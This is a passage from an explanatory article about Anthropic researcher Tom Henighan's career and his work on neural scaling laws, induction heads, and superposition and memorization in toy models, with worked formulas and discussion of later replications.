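# Tom Henighan's research on scaling laws and superposition

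## Henighan's career and his part in Anthropic's early papers

Tom Henighan is a machine-learning researcher at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude language models. He trained as a physicist and worked at OpenAI before he joined Anthropic in 2021 as one of its first employees. He has published mostly on scaling laws and mechanistic interpretability. Scaling laws are fitted formulas that predict how well a model will perform from its size, its training data and the amount of computation used to train it. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to use a trained network's internal numbers to work out what it is computing. Much of this work is a search for features, which are properties of the input that the network represents and that a person could recognise.

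A laboratory with a reliable scaling law can estimate what a large training run will achieve before paying for it. Readable features, if researchers can find enough of them, would let people check a model's workings as well as its answers. Teams did nearly all of the research, some with around thirty authors, so the evidence for Henighan's own share is mostly in marks beside authors' names and in contributions statements.

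### From phonons to language models

Most public information about Henighan's career comes from his homepage, *Tom Henighan*. He earned a bachelor's degree in engineering physics at Ohio State University, where he and his co-authors built a microscopic pump driven by a magnetically spun bead. He then spent a Fulbright year in Cees Dekker's biophysics laboratory at Delft. The group worked on magnetic tweezers, instruments that pull on single DNA molecules, and found ways to measure hundreds of molecules at once instead of a few.

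Henighan finished his doctorate at Stanford in 2016 under David Reis. He studied phonons, the collective vibrations of atoms in a solid, using the Linac Coherent Light Source, an X-ray laser with pulses short enough to follow those vibrations. He and his colleagues measured vibrations in iron of up to 3.5 trillion cycles a second.

Henighan came to machine learning through coursework. For a Stanford class in 2015, he and a partner predicted how members of Congress would vote from their party and campaign contributions, without using their voting records. Two years later he built a model that answered questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. He then worked as an engineer at Beehive AI. His profile on The Org, a site of company directories, lists him on OpenAI's safety team from July 2019 to January 2021 and at Anthropic from that month on. At OpenAI he studied scaling laws and contributed to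 GPT-3, the 2020 language model with 175 billion parameters.

### What a language model computes

A language model takes in text as a series of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or special characters, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Nearly all the models in Henighan's papers are transformers, networks with two main kinds of layer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which Henighan co-wrote, explains that attention layers move information between token positions, while multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers use collections of neurons to process the information at each position.

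A neuron here is a small unit of arithmetic that takes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs one number, its activation. The weights are among the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. After training, the parameters stay fixed while the activations change with every text. The scaling papers use N for the number of parameters, excluding those in the embedding tables, which turn each token into a list of numbers at the start.

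Take the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model of 2024, continues it with "Austin". During training, a model meets huge numbers of such cases and pays a penalty on each one, equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that really came next:

loss on one token = −ln(probability of the correct token)

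If the model gives "Austin" a probability of 0.9, the penalty is about 0.11 nats (a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms). At 0.5 the penalty is 0.69, and at 0.01 it is 4.6. The loss is the average of these penalties. Training repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss, and the compute, C, is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes.

The model might have predicted "Austin" with a low loss because it had memorised a similar sentence, or because it had inferred Texas from Dallas and then Austin from Texas. To find out which, Lindsey and colleagues trained a second network to imitate the MLP layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku, using 30 million features in place of neurons. They found features for Texas between the ones for Dallas and the ones that promote the word "Austin". When they suppressed the Texas features in the original model and switched on California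 features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

The model does use the two-step route in this case, though Lindsey and colleagues also found a shortcut running alongside it. The example is a hand-picked success. Their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they warn that the method would quite possibly miss the computation that matters in a safety audit.

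### Infrastructure and the first circuits papers

Part of Henighan's job at Anthropic was to make experiments like these possible. He writes that he helped build and manage the core infrastructure the company used to train and evaluate its models.

An appendix to *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the companion to the Dallas paper and also co-written by Henighan, illustrates the infrastructure this research needs. Before researchers can look for features, they have to run text through the model, record the activations and store them where a second network can train on them. Recording every layer takes no more arithmetic than recording one, but it multiplies the network traffic by the number of layers. The second network's features are spread across many chips. Each chip computes a partial prediction from its own share, and the system has to add these predictions together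 at every training step. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that five million features for a fairly small open model, with nine billion parameters, would take roughly 3,800 hours of computing on an H100, a high-end AI chip.

A dagger marks Henighan as a "Core Infrastructure Contributor" to Anthropic's first two interpretability papers, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) and *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022). He does not have the asterisk that both papers use for a "Core Research Contributor". In the first paper, Nelson Elhage has both marks, while Nicholas Joseph and Ben Mann, like Henighan, have only the dagger. It would therefore be a mistake to treat the hypotheses in these papers as Henighan's personal ideas, though the interpretability programme he later helped to lead began with them.

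In the 2021 paper, Elhage and colleagues studied transformers with only one or two layers and no MLPs, which are simple enough for a near-complete mathematical account. Their most interesting finding was a mechanism they named the induction head, which appeared in the two-layer models but not in the one-layer ones.

An attention head is one of several units that work in parallel inside an attention layer. For each token, it gives weights to the earlier tokens and copies information forward from those with the most weight. An induction head depends on another head in an earlier layer. Suppose the text so far is "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". The earlier head has already copied into each position a record of the token just before it, so the position of "sat" contains a record of "cat". At the second "cat", the induction head uses that record to find "sat" and raises the probability that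 "sat" comes next. In symbols, the rule is [A][B] … [A] → [B]. It applies whatever A and B are, even in a string of random tokens, so the model cannot be relying on memorised common phrases.

The following year, Olsson and colleagues went further and proposed that heads of this kind might account for most in-context learning in large models. In-context learning is the improvement in a model's predictions as it processes more of a text, with no change to its parameters. They took their measure of it from the 2020 scaling-law paper by Jared Kaplan and others, which Henighan also co-wrote. The score is the loss on the 500th token minus the loss on the 50th, averaged over many texts. A more negative score means that the model's predictions improve more with context. They admit that the two positions are somewhat arbitrary, but report that other choices lead to the same conclusions.

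For "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" (2022), Henighan and his coauthors followed 34 transformers through training and ran more than 50,000 ablations, tests in which they disabled one attention head and measured the effect. Every model with more than one layer changed abruptly early in training, visible as a bump in the loss curve. Induction heads formed during this change, and the models gained most of their in-context learning at the same time. When the researchers altered the architecture so that induction heads could form earlier or later, the timing of the gain shifted too. Disabling the induction heads in small models removed much of the in-context learning.

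The evidence is quite strong for small models without MLPs, because the ablations show cause and effect and the mathematics explains the mechanism. For large models, Olsson and colleagues call the claim that induction heads account for "most" in-context learning only moderately supported and correlational. They identify induction heads by literal copying of random tokens, while the larger claim needs the same heads to match more loosely, so that a passage resembling an earlier one leads to a similar continuation. They show examples of heads that do this, but examples don't establish that such heads account for most in-context learning. The test with altered architectures is also limited, since a change that delays induction heads could equally delay any other mechanism that needs two layers to work together.

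The abrupt change may be the more lasting finding. Scaling laws describe smooth averages over enormous numbers of tokens, but this was a visible kink in the training curve that appeared as an identifiable mechanism formed inside the model. Olsson and colleagues suggested that the change could connect interpretability with scaling laws, the two subjects that most of Henighan's publications cover.

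### Measuring behaviour against size

In the same years, Henighan co-authored several Anthropic papers on how models behave. These papers continued the scaling work's practice of studying how results change as models grow, rather than testing only one model.

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) was the company's first paper on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. As Henighan summarises it, the team compared the scaling trends of three simple techniques. Prompting puts instructions or sample conversations before the user's text without changing the model's parameters. Imitation learning trains the model further on examples of good behaviour. Preference modelling trains a model to score answers, usually from people's judgements about which of two answers is better. Comparing techniques at only one model size can lead to choosing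 the wrong one, because a technique that wins on a small model can fall behind on a large one. The team also looked for ways to simplify the techniques and make them work with fewer examples. Henighan has a dagger on this paper as well.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) used preference modelling to train an assistant. People compare answers, a preference model learns to predict their choices, and the assistant is trained to produce answers that the model scores highly. Henighan is one of about thirty authors, and his name has no special mark in the author list.

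Henighan is the fourth author of *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), which examined whether a model can tell when it is right. The team had models judge whether their own statements were true and predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. The models could mostly do both. If this ability is dependable, it is very useful, because a model that can flag its doubtful answers is much easier to work with than one that gives wrong answers without warning. The findings are about models from 2022, so they are weak evidence of how well current models know their limits.

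*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) was Anthropic's first paper on societal impacts. It discusses the technical traits of large models and the motives and difficulties of the people who build and deploy them. Henighan's name is again marked with a dagger.

### From the dagger to the lead

His credits change in 2023, when he is the first of four equal lead authors on *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, a study of very small networks. A year later, Anthropic attempted to extract millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, then its medium-sized commercial model. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), the later edition of the 2024 paper on that work, has an unusually clear contributions statement. Henighan led the project on dictionary learning, the team's name for its method of finding features, and coordinated the section on features relevant to safety.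 This is the credit in his record that best supports calling a project his. Chris Olah gave high-level research guidance, and Shan Carter managed the interpretability team as a whole.

The 2025 paper about Claude 3.5 Haiku lists him as a co-author, under "Thomas Henighan", without the marks that identify lead and core contributors. He was still doing infrastructure work five years after he joined Anthropic. The acknowledgments of *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (January 2026), an Anthropic study of whether models can detect their own internal states, credit him and Craig Citro with supporting the systems that collected activations and sampled text in the main experiments.

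Few of Henighan's personal opinions are on record. His homepage lists papers, theses, class projects and weekend experiments, but no essays or statements about AI policy or risks. In November 2020 he gave a 33-minute podcast interview, Last Week in AI's *OpenAI's "Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling"* (2020). It covered a paper he and his OpenAI colleagues had just published, which extended scaling laws from text to images, video and mathematics.

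## Scaling laws at OpenAI, 2020 to 2021

Henighan's scaling papers at OpenAI all follow the same procedure: train many models of different sizes, plot the loss of each one, and look for a simple curve through the points. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, did this for text. They used transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, and about 23 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. With enough data and training time, the loss followed a power law in the number of parameters:

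L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076, where N_c ≈ 8.8 × 10¹³

Doubling the number of parameters, N, multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95, whether the model starts at a million parameters or a billion. Halving the loss through size alone would take a model about 9,000 times larger. The loss also followed power laws in data and compute, with exponents of 0.095 and 0.050 respectively. Changing the network's ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 had only a slight effect on the loss.

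Henighan contributed the experiments on LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time and carries forward a fixed-size memory. Trained on the same data, LSTMs predicted the early tokens of a passage as well as transformers did. But their predictions stopped improving after fewer than 100 tokens of context, while the transformers' predictions kept improving across all 1,024 tokens. So the choice of architecture can matter a good deal, even if a transformer's exact proportions don't.

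The contributions statement of the GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), lists Henighan among eight people who built the test tasks and their supporting software.

### A power law plus a constant

Loss on text can't fall to zero, because even a perfect reader can't always know the next word. A pure power law has no such limit, so Kaplan and colleagues knew that their curves had to flatten eventually, but they saw no sign of it in their data.

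Images showed the flattening clearly. In October 2020, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, extended the method to images, video, captioned pictures and math problems, and fitted a formula with a constant in it:

L(x) = L∞ + (x₀ / x)^α

Here x can be parameters, compute or data. L∞ is the irreducible loss, which remains however large x becomes, and the second term is the reducible loss. Henighan is the first of three equal lead authors. He ran and analysed the image and video experiments and maintained the experiment and data analysis code. Kaplan did the math experiments, wrote the paper and led the research with Sam McCandlish. Mor Katz did the work on captioned images.

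A coin shows why the two terms have a natural interpretation. Suppose a model gives heads a probability of 0.9 when the coin is fair. Its average penalty is 1.20 nats. A perfect model would give each side 0.5 and still pay 0.69, because the coin is unpredictable. That 0.69 is the coin's entropy. The other 0.51 is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. The same split holds for any data:

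loss = entropy of the data + KL divergence between the data and the model

The entropy of the data is fixed, while the KL divergence shrinks as the model improves. Henighan and colleagues therefore interpret L∞ as an estimate of the entropy and the reducible loss as an estimate of the KL divergence. They explicitly assume that a transformer could match the data distribution exactly with unlimited data, and then unlimited size and compute. If transformers could never learn some part of the distribution, L∞ would include the resulting loss and overstate the entropy.

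Their one consistency check was to estimate the constant both by varying the data and by varying the compute. For images of 16 by 16 pixels, the estimates were 2,013 and 2,023 nats per image, respectively. For 8 by 8 images, they were 599 and 602. The estimates agree well, but both come from transformers, so the check would not reveal a limitation shared by all transformers.

The math problems show that not every fitted constant can be read as an entropy. Each problem has one right answer, so the true entropy is zero, yet the fit on the harder test problems gave a constant of 0.28 nats, possibly because some of those problems were outside the training range. For text, the team could not get a meaningful estimate of the entropy, even with the GPT-3 results.

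### What the last few percent are worth

The image models predicted pictures one colour value at a time. A picture of 32 by 32 pixels has three colours per pixel, so it becomes a sequence of 3,072 tokens. For these pictures the fit was

L(N) = 2.20 + (N / 63)^−0.13

At one million parameters this gives a loss of about 2.48 nats per token, and at one billion it gives 2.32. Of each figure, 2.20 nats is the estimated entropy, which a larger model cannot remove. The thousandfold increase in size therefore reduces the total loss by less than 7%, but it reduces the removable part by about 59%, from 0.284 to 0.116 nats per token. Over a whole picture, the removable part falls from roughly 870 nats to roughly 360.

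Models with about a billion parameters came within a few nats per image of the lowest possible loss on 8 by 8 pixel images, so they model images of that size almost perfectly. Getting within one nat per image would take about 1,900 petaflop-days of compute at 8 by 8 and 1.7 × 10¹⁰ at 16 by 16. One petaflop-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day. The fit gives 2.7 × 10²⁶ petaflop-days at 32 by 32, but it is extrapolated so far that this mostly shows nobody will reach that target by scaling up these models.

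Henighan and colleagues tested whether the remaining reducible loss matters in practice by turning their 32 by 32 image models into classifiers for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They removed the output layer, averaged the final activations over all the pixels, attached a new classification layer and trained the whole network further. For comparison, they trained identical networks on classification from scratch.

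Pretraining barely helped the small models but greatly helped the large ones. Among the pretrained models, classification loss and error rate followed a power law in model size. This trend continued well past ten million parameters, where the image-generation loss had begun to level off. The team concluded that a lot of meaningful information may lie in the "last few bits" above the irreducible loss.

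The conclusion is plausible, but size and pretraining loss changed together in this experiment, so larger networks might simply adapt better to a new task. The networks trained from scratch are evidence against this, because they overfitted and did not show the same steady gains. The team also suggests that pretraining might mainly protect large models from overfitting. A cleaner test would vary the pretraining loss while holding size fixed.

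On math problems, larger models extrapolated better only because they had learned the training problems better. Henighan and colleagues trained models on generated problems in algebra, arithmetic, calculus and other areas, with difficulty levels from 3 to 10, and tested them on levels from 1 to 19. Larger models did better on the hard levels, but models of different sizes with the same training loss had nearly identical results at every level.

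### How to spend a compute budget

Training compute is roughly C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens processed, so with a fixed compute budget, a larger model must train on less data. Kaplan and colleagues had found that the best model size for text grows as C^0.73. Henighan and colleagues found exponents between 0.64 and 0.75 in their other domains and summarised them as N ∝ C^0.7. With ten times the compute, the best model would therefore have about 5 times the parameters (10^0.7) and train on only 2 times the data (10^0.3). Henighan and colleagues had not expected the exponent to be so similar across such different kinds of data.

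Section 6 of the same paper describes a problem with this recipe. The recipe increases the amount of data slowly, and a separate trend, L(D), gives the lowest loss that a given amount of data allows. If both trends continue, the compute trend eventually predicts a loss below that limit, which is impossible. Kaplan and colleagues had already found that the two trends cross for text at around 10⁴ petaflop-days and a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten.

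For images, Henighan and colleagues suggested that the cause was inefficient training. Small models don't learn everything they could from one pass through the data, and larger models come closer. Part of the steep improvement with compute would then come from removing this inefficiency, and that part would end once the inefficiency was gone. In that case, they wrote, "the relative scaling of optimal model and dataset sizes may eventually change". Any such change would come at scales that nobody had yet reached.

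Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found that the recipe was already wrong for the models of the day. They trained more than 400 language models, with up to 16 billion parameters, and estimated the exponent in three ways. Taking the lowest loss at each point along the training curves gave 0.50. Fixing nine compute budgets and finding the best size for each gave 0.49. The third method, which gave 0.46, fitted a formula to all the final losses:

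L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is an irreducible loss, as in Henighan's formula. The other terms are the loss added by a finite model and by finite training. The best split of a compute budget C balances those two terms, which makes N grow as C^(β/(α+β)). When α and β are about equal, the exponent is about one half, so with ten times the compute, parameters and data should each increase by a factor of roughly 3.2.

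To test this, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters, had used about the same compute to train on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tasks. This is strong evidence against the older recipe because the comparison was direct and at full scale.

### Why the two answers differed

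Hoffmann and colleagues attributed much of the discrepancy to the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment during training. Training usually ends with a gradual reduction in this rate. The 2020 text study used one long schedule for every run, so a model measured early had not yet benefited from the reduction, and short training runs looked worse than they would have with a schedule that fit their length.

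Two teams later found that this was not the main cause. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, pointed to the embedding tables, which the OpenAI papers left out of N. In a text model with about ten million other parameters, the tables make up half the total. Their share shrinks as models grow, so the count without them rises faster than the full count, which raises the exponent. When Pearce and Song excluded the tables from the Chinchilla formula and applied it to the older range of model sizes, they got exponents of 0.74 to 0.78. They also trained five tiny models and got 0.49 with the tables counted and 0.74 without.

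Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, worked with larger models, of up to 901 million parameters, and more than 900 training runs. They first reproduced the 2020 result as it stood before a correction for batch size (the amount of data in each training step), when the exponent was 0.88. Then they changed one thing at a time, on two collections of web text:

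| Setup | Exponent, OpenWebText2 | Exponent, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction of the 2020 method | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Count the compute of the last layer | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Match the learning-rate reduction to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tune the optimizer for each model size, with no reduction | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The warm-up, an initial period in which the learning rate rises, lasted about 1.6 billion tokens in the 2020 study, which is more than some small models should have trained on in total. The final row is the strongest evidence against the learning-rate explanation, because the exponent reached one half without any reduction in the learning rate.

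Both teams trained only on text, so their results do not fully explain the exponent of 0.7 for images. The embedding correction should matter less for images, because pixel models need entries for only 256 colour values, compared with about 50,000 text tokens. By the same arithmetic, the embedding tables stop dominating the parameter count at a few hundred thousand parameters instead of ten million. Batch size is a more likely explanation. Henighan and colleagues say they did not correct for it because that would have needed extra experiments in every domain.

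The Chinchilla result has held up fairly well. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) altered the parameter counts behind it in several ways and found that the main conclusions held even when the counts were off by sizable amounts. Its formula may still have room for improvement. *Skaling* (2026) combines Chinchilla's exponents with the 2020 text paper's way of linking model size and data, which cut the error in extrapolating to larger models by about two thirds on one full set of training runs.

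Many developers now deliberately depart from the Chinchilla ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this ratio gives the lowest loss only for a fixed training budget. A smaller model trained for longer needs more training compute to reach the same loss, but it takes less compute to run.

### Pretraining as extra data

Henighan's last scaling paper from OpenAI, *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues, 2021), measured how much training on one kind of data helps a model learn another. The team trained models on English text, fine-tuned them on Python code, and measured how much more Python a model trained from scratch would have needed to reach the same loss. They called this the effective data transferred, D_T, and fitted D_T = k · D_F^α · N^β, where D_F is the amount of fine-tuning data in characters and N is the model's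 size. For text to Python, k was 19,000, α was 0.18 and β was 0.38, so making the model 10 times larger raised D_T about as much as using 100 times more fine-tuning data. The formula applies when fine-tuning data is scarce. With plenty of Python, pretraining hurt the smallest models, an effect the team named "ossification". They tested only one target, Python, and did not tune their settings for fine-tuning. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) proposed a different formula, with a separate term for a "transfer gap".

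### Why loss follows a power law

None of these papers could explain the curves. Kaplan and colleagues admitted that they had no solid theoretical understanding of any of their scaling laws, which made it hard to know when to trust the laws. Much of the recent work tries to explain them through the statistics of language. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) links these statistics to neural scaling through a chain of theorems that starts from Zipf's law, the observation that a word's frequency falls as a power of its rank.

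Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, went further and predicted the exponent for data. Their argument depends on how far back in a text a model can usefully look. The correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, as n^−β. A training set of D tokens has sampling noise of about D^−1/2, which hides any weaker correlation, so the usable distance grows as D^(1/(2β)). More context also makes the next token easier to predict, and the remaining uncertainty approaches its floor as n^−γ. Together these give

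L(D) − H∞ ∝ D^(−γ/(2β))

where H∞ is the uncertainty that remains with unlimited context. The prediction closely matched the results of training on short stories and on Wikipedia articles. It has no parameters to adjust, although the team had to estimate γ from the losses of trained models. It also covers only the case where data is the bottleneck, so it does not settle how to divide a compute budget.

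*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) questions whether scaling laws come from power laws in the data. Cagnetta and colleagues cite experiments with random walks on graphs in which the loss follows a power law although the data has no such structure. Another proposal derives the law from superposition, the packing of many features into fewer dimensions. Henighan's image results are hard to reconcile with any explanation specific to language, because the loss on images followed the same kind of law in model size and compute as the loss on text, even though only the loss on text followed a power law across positions in the sequence.

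Yan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?*, asked whether all of the cross-entropy loss scales or only part of it. They split the loss into three parts. The first, error-entropy, depends only on where the correct token ranks among the model's predictions. The other two depend on the probabilities the model assigns to those ranks. Across 32 models, only error-entropy followed a consistent power law. Error-entropy made up nearly 90% of the loss in small models and a smaller share in large ones, which would explain why the loss improves more slowly than expected at large scale.

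On Wikipedia text, a power law fitted error-entropy only slightly better than the ordinary loss, explaining 86% of the variation across all the models, against 84%. Yan and colleagues fitted power laws without a constant for irreducible loss, and a curve that has an irreducible loss will always seem to slow down compared with such a power law. They cite reports of a slowdown beyond what a constant would produce, but these fits do not test for one.

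## Superposition and memorization in small models

Researchers who examine a network one neuron at a time often find polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) cites a neuron that Chris Olah and others described in 2017, which was part of an image model and responded to two types of animal faces and to car bodies. Such neurons make interpretability harder, because a researcher who sees this one fire can't tell whether the network has detected a face or a car.

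The superposition hypothesis is one explanation. Suppose that each feature is a direction in the space of a layer's activations. A layer with 1,000 neurons has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to each other, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. A network could use these to represent more features than it has neurons, and each neuron would then take part in many features. When one feature is active, the features that overlap with it would seem slightly active too, which is called interference.

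Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, tested whether networks really learn to do this. Nobody knows the true features of a real network in advance, so they invented some. Each input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. Each number is zero with probability S (the sparsity) and otherwise a random value between 0 and 1. The model compresses the list into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild it:

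h = Wx

x' = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of W is the direction representing one feature. The bias b adds an adjustable constant to each output, and the ReLU replaces negative outputs with zero. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x', weighted by each feature's importance.

### Why extra features can be worth the interference

In the smallest case, two features share one dimension. With W = [1, −1], the compressed number is h = x₁ − x₂, which is positive if only the first feature is active and negative if only the second is. In either case, the ReLU returns the right value for the active feature and zero for the other. The model makes a mistake only when both are active.

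In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate the average error when a model has one dimension for two features, each of which is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. A model that gives the dimension to one feature and always outputs zero for the other has an average error of p. A model that shares the dimension has an average error of 2p², because it misses both features whenever they occur together. At p = 0.01 the errors are 0.01 and 0.0002, so sharing reduces the error by a factor of 50. The ReLU is essential because a purely linear readout can never explain more than half of the variance in either feature, however rare the features are.

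Elhage and colleagues extended the argument to any number of features by splitting the loss according to how many are active. An input with k particular features active and the rest zero has probability (1−S)ᵏSⁿ⁻ᵏ, so when S is close to 1, nearly all nonzero inputs have only one active feature. Interference then produces only false signals on inactive features. The ReLU removes the negative signals without increasing the loss, and a slightly negative bias removes small positive ones. A linear model can do neither, and never gains from storing more features than it has dimensions.

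In experiments with 20 features and 5 dimensions, models trained on dense inputs kept the five most important features and dropped the rest. As the inputs became sparser, the models stored more features, at first in pairs that pointed in opposite directions.

### Five features in two dimensions

Five equally important, sparse features in two dimensions form a regular pentagon, with neighbouring directions 72 degrees apart. If the feature vectors have length 1, the overlap (dot product) is cos 72° = 0.31 between neighbours and cos 144° = −0.81 between features further apart. Activating one feature at full strength therefore produces raw outputs of 1, 0.31, 0.31, −0.81 and −0.81. The ReLU sets the two negative values to zero. A negative bias reduces the two remaining false signals, and slightly longer vectors compensate for the bias's reduction of the true signal.

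Elhage and colleagues measured how much room each feature has with a quantity called feature dimensionality:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

Wᵢ is the feature's direction and Ŵᵢ is the same direction scaled to length 1. The sum includes the feature itself. For the pentagon, the sum is 1 + 2 × 0.31² + 2 × 0.81² = 2.5, so each feature has a dimensionality of 1/2.5 = 2/5, and the five features together fill exactly two dimensions. A feature with a dimension to itself has a dimensionality of 1, and a feature in an opposite pair has a dimensionality of 1/2.

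In a larger model with 400 features and 30 dimensions, the scores clustered at a few fractions that matched triangles, tetrahedra and other regular shapes. Elhage and colleagues suspected that this geometry was at least partly specific to the toy model. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI independently reproduced the core results. Redwood also found that the boundaries between dropping a feature, having it share a dimension and giving it its own were quite different with other activation functions. Superposition occurs in these models, but its exact form depends on how they are built.

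Henighan contributed to this paper mostly through discussion. The contributions statement lists him among 13 authors especially involved in the conversations that produced the theory, and credits others with the experiments. He and Olah later added a comment on "pressure", the number of features competing for space. They found that the shapes often became cleaner when more features competed, particularly at high sparsity, and that longer training seemed to help too. They described this as a brief look that needed more work.

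### Memorising examples instead of features

The 2022 models trained on unlimited fresh inputs, so they had nothing to memorise. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (2023), Henighan, Carter and colleagues gave the same model a fixed set of T training examples. Henighan ran the experiments with help from Tristan Hume and Nelson Elhage, and wrote the first draft. Olah had predicted that the effect would appear in roughly this setup, but Henighan had to do careful tuning to produce it.

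Each example had 10,000 features, each zero with probability 0.999, so a typical example had about ten active features. The team scaled every example to length 1. The models had only two hidden dimensions, so everything they stored could be plotted on a page.

When the team trained the models on few examples, the feature directions looked disordered. But the hidden vectors of the T training examples, h = Wx, formed a regular polygon with T corners. The models had stored the examples themselves, much as the earlier models had stored features. Each example had a dimensionality of 2/T, just as each feature in the pentagon has a dimensionality of 2/5.

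This works because two sparse examples share an active feature only about 1% of the time. They are therefore almost always at right angles in the original space, and the model can treat each one as a feature that never occurs together with any other. A corner of a regular polygon extends further in its own direction than any other corner does, so the bias can cancel the signal from every other example and leave only the right one. As T grows, the corners get closer together and this difference shrinks. To rebuild the examples exactly, the polygon needs a radius of 1/√(1 − cos(2π/T)), which is 1.2 for five examples and 6.8 for thirty. With infinite numerical precision, the model could memorise any number of examples at right angles to each other. But training included weight decay, which penalises large weights, and the hidden vectors were longest at around T = 30.

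When trained on many examples, the models instead arranged five of the 10,000 features in a pentagon and mostly ignored the other 9,995. The team called these five "generalizing features" because they are useful on new data, but a model that has learned them still reconstructs very little of a typical input.

At intermediate dataset sizes, neither pattern was clear, and the loss on new examples rose with more data before falling again, which is called double descent. The rise also appeared in models with more hidden dimensions, which train more reliably, so it isn't just a result of using only two. Stronger weight decay removed the rise and longer training made it larger, as in earlier work on double descent.

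### Replications and a correction

Adam Jermyn, then an independent researcher, repeated the experiment and found the same three regimes. His numbers were quite different, as his comment published with the paper reports:

| | Original | Jermyn's replication |
|---|---|---|
| Middle regime begins | T ≈ 700 | T ≈ 100 |
| Generalizing features appear | T = 5,000 | T = 20,000 |
| Test loss in the middle regime | about 1.01 | up to 5,000 |

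Henighan and colleagues replied that some training setting probably differed between the two experiments, though they didn't know which. They weren't very concerned, because they cared about whether the transition exists and not exactly where it occurs. That is a fair answer about the location, but the difference in loss is harder to dismiss. Every example has length 1, so a model that outputs only zeros has a loss of exactly 1. In the middle regime, the original models were about 1% worse than that, while some of Jermyn's produced enormous wrong answers.

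Marius Hobbhahn, then a PhD student at Tübingen, reproduced most of the findings with a tenth as many features and less sparsity. He also found double descent with other loss functions and with an extra ReLU between the layers.

Jermyn then asked what determines when a model switches to learning features. The switch depended on sparsity. Models learned features once the data contained each one about ten times, which takes about 10,000 examples at a sparsity of 0.999. This pattern was less tidy in models with more hidden dimensions. Changing the weight decay did not move the switch, which is evidence against the possibility that it happens because weight decay stops the polygon from growing.

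The team worried that superposition might not explain the middle regime. In a July 2023 note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Jermyn, Olah and Henighan reported that much of the strange behaviour came from failed training. When they tried a range of learning rates, memorising gave the lowest training loss up to about 500,000 examples, and the generalising solution fit the training data better beyond that point. Above roughly 1,000 examples, too many examples overlap to be stored exactly, so the better-trained models stored clusters of related examples instead.

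The note removes the apparent counterexample, but it also changes what Jermyn's rule means. A set of 500,000 examples contains each feature about 500 times, not ten. The rule's ten sightings therefore roughly mark when those training runs switched to features, long before features became the best fit to the training data. The models seem to have generalised early partly because training failed to find the better way to memorise. The note presents its results as preliminary, like those in a lab meeting talk.

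### Repeated text in language models

Jermyn also tested datasets in which some examples appear more than once. In a set of 30,000 examples, one that appeared five times replaced one of the five features in the pentagon. When more than five examples were repeated often enough, they replaced all five features.

A rough calculation explains the threshold. Learning a feature helps on about T(1−S) examples. Memorising an example that appears R times helps with its n(1−S) active features on each appearance. Memorising is therefore a better use of space when R exceeds about T/n. The experiments roughly matched this, with a threshold of 0.4 T/n when T/n was large. When T/n was small, the models needed more repeats than the calculation predicts.

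Henighan and other Anthropic researchers had already seen something similar in language models. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained transformers on 100 billion tokens each. In the main experiment, 90% of the tokens were unique and the other 10% came from repeating a small sample, which could be 1% of the total repeated 10 times or 0.01% repeated 1,000 times.

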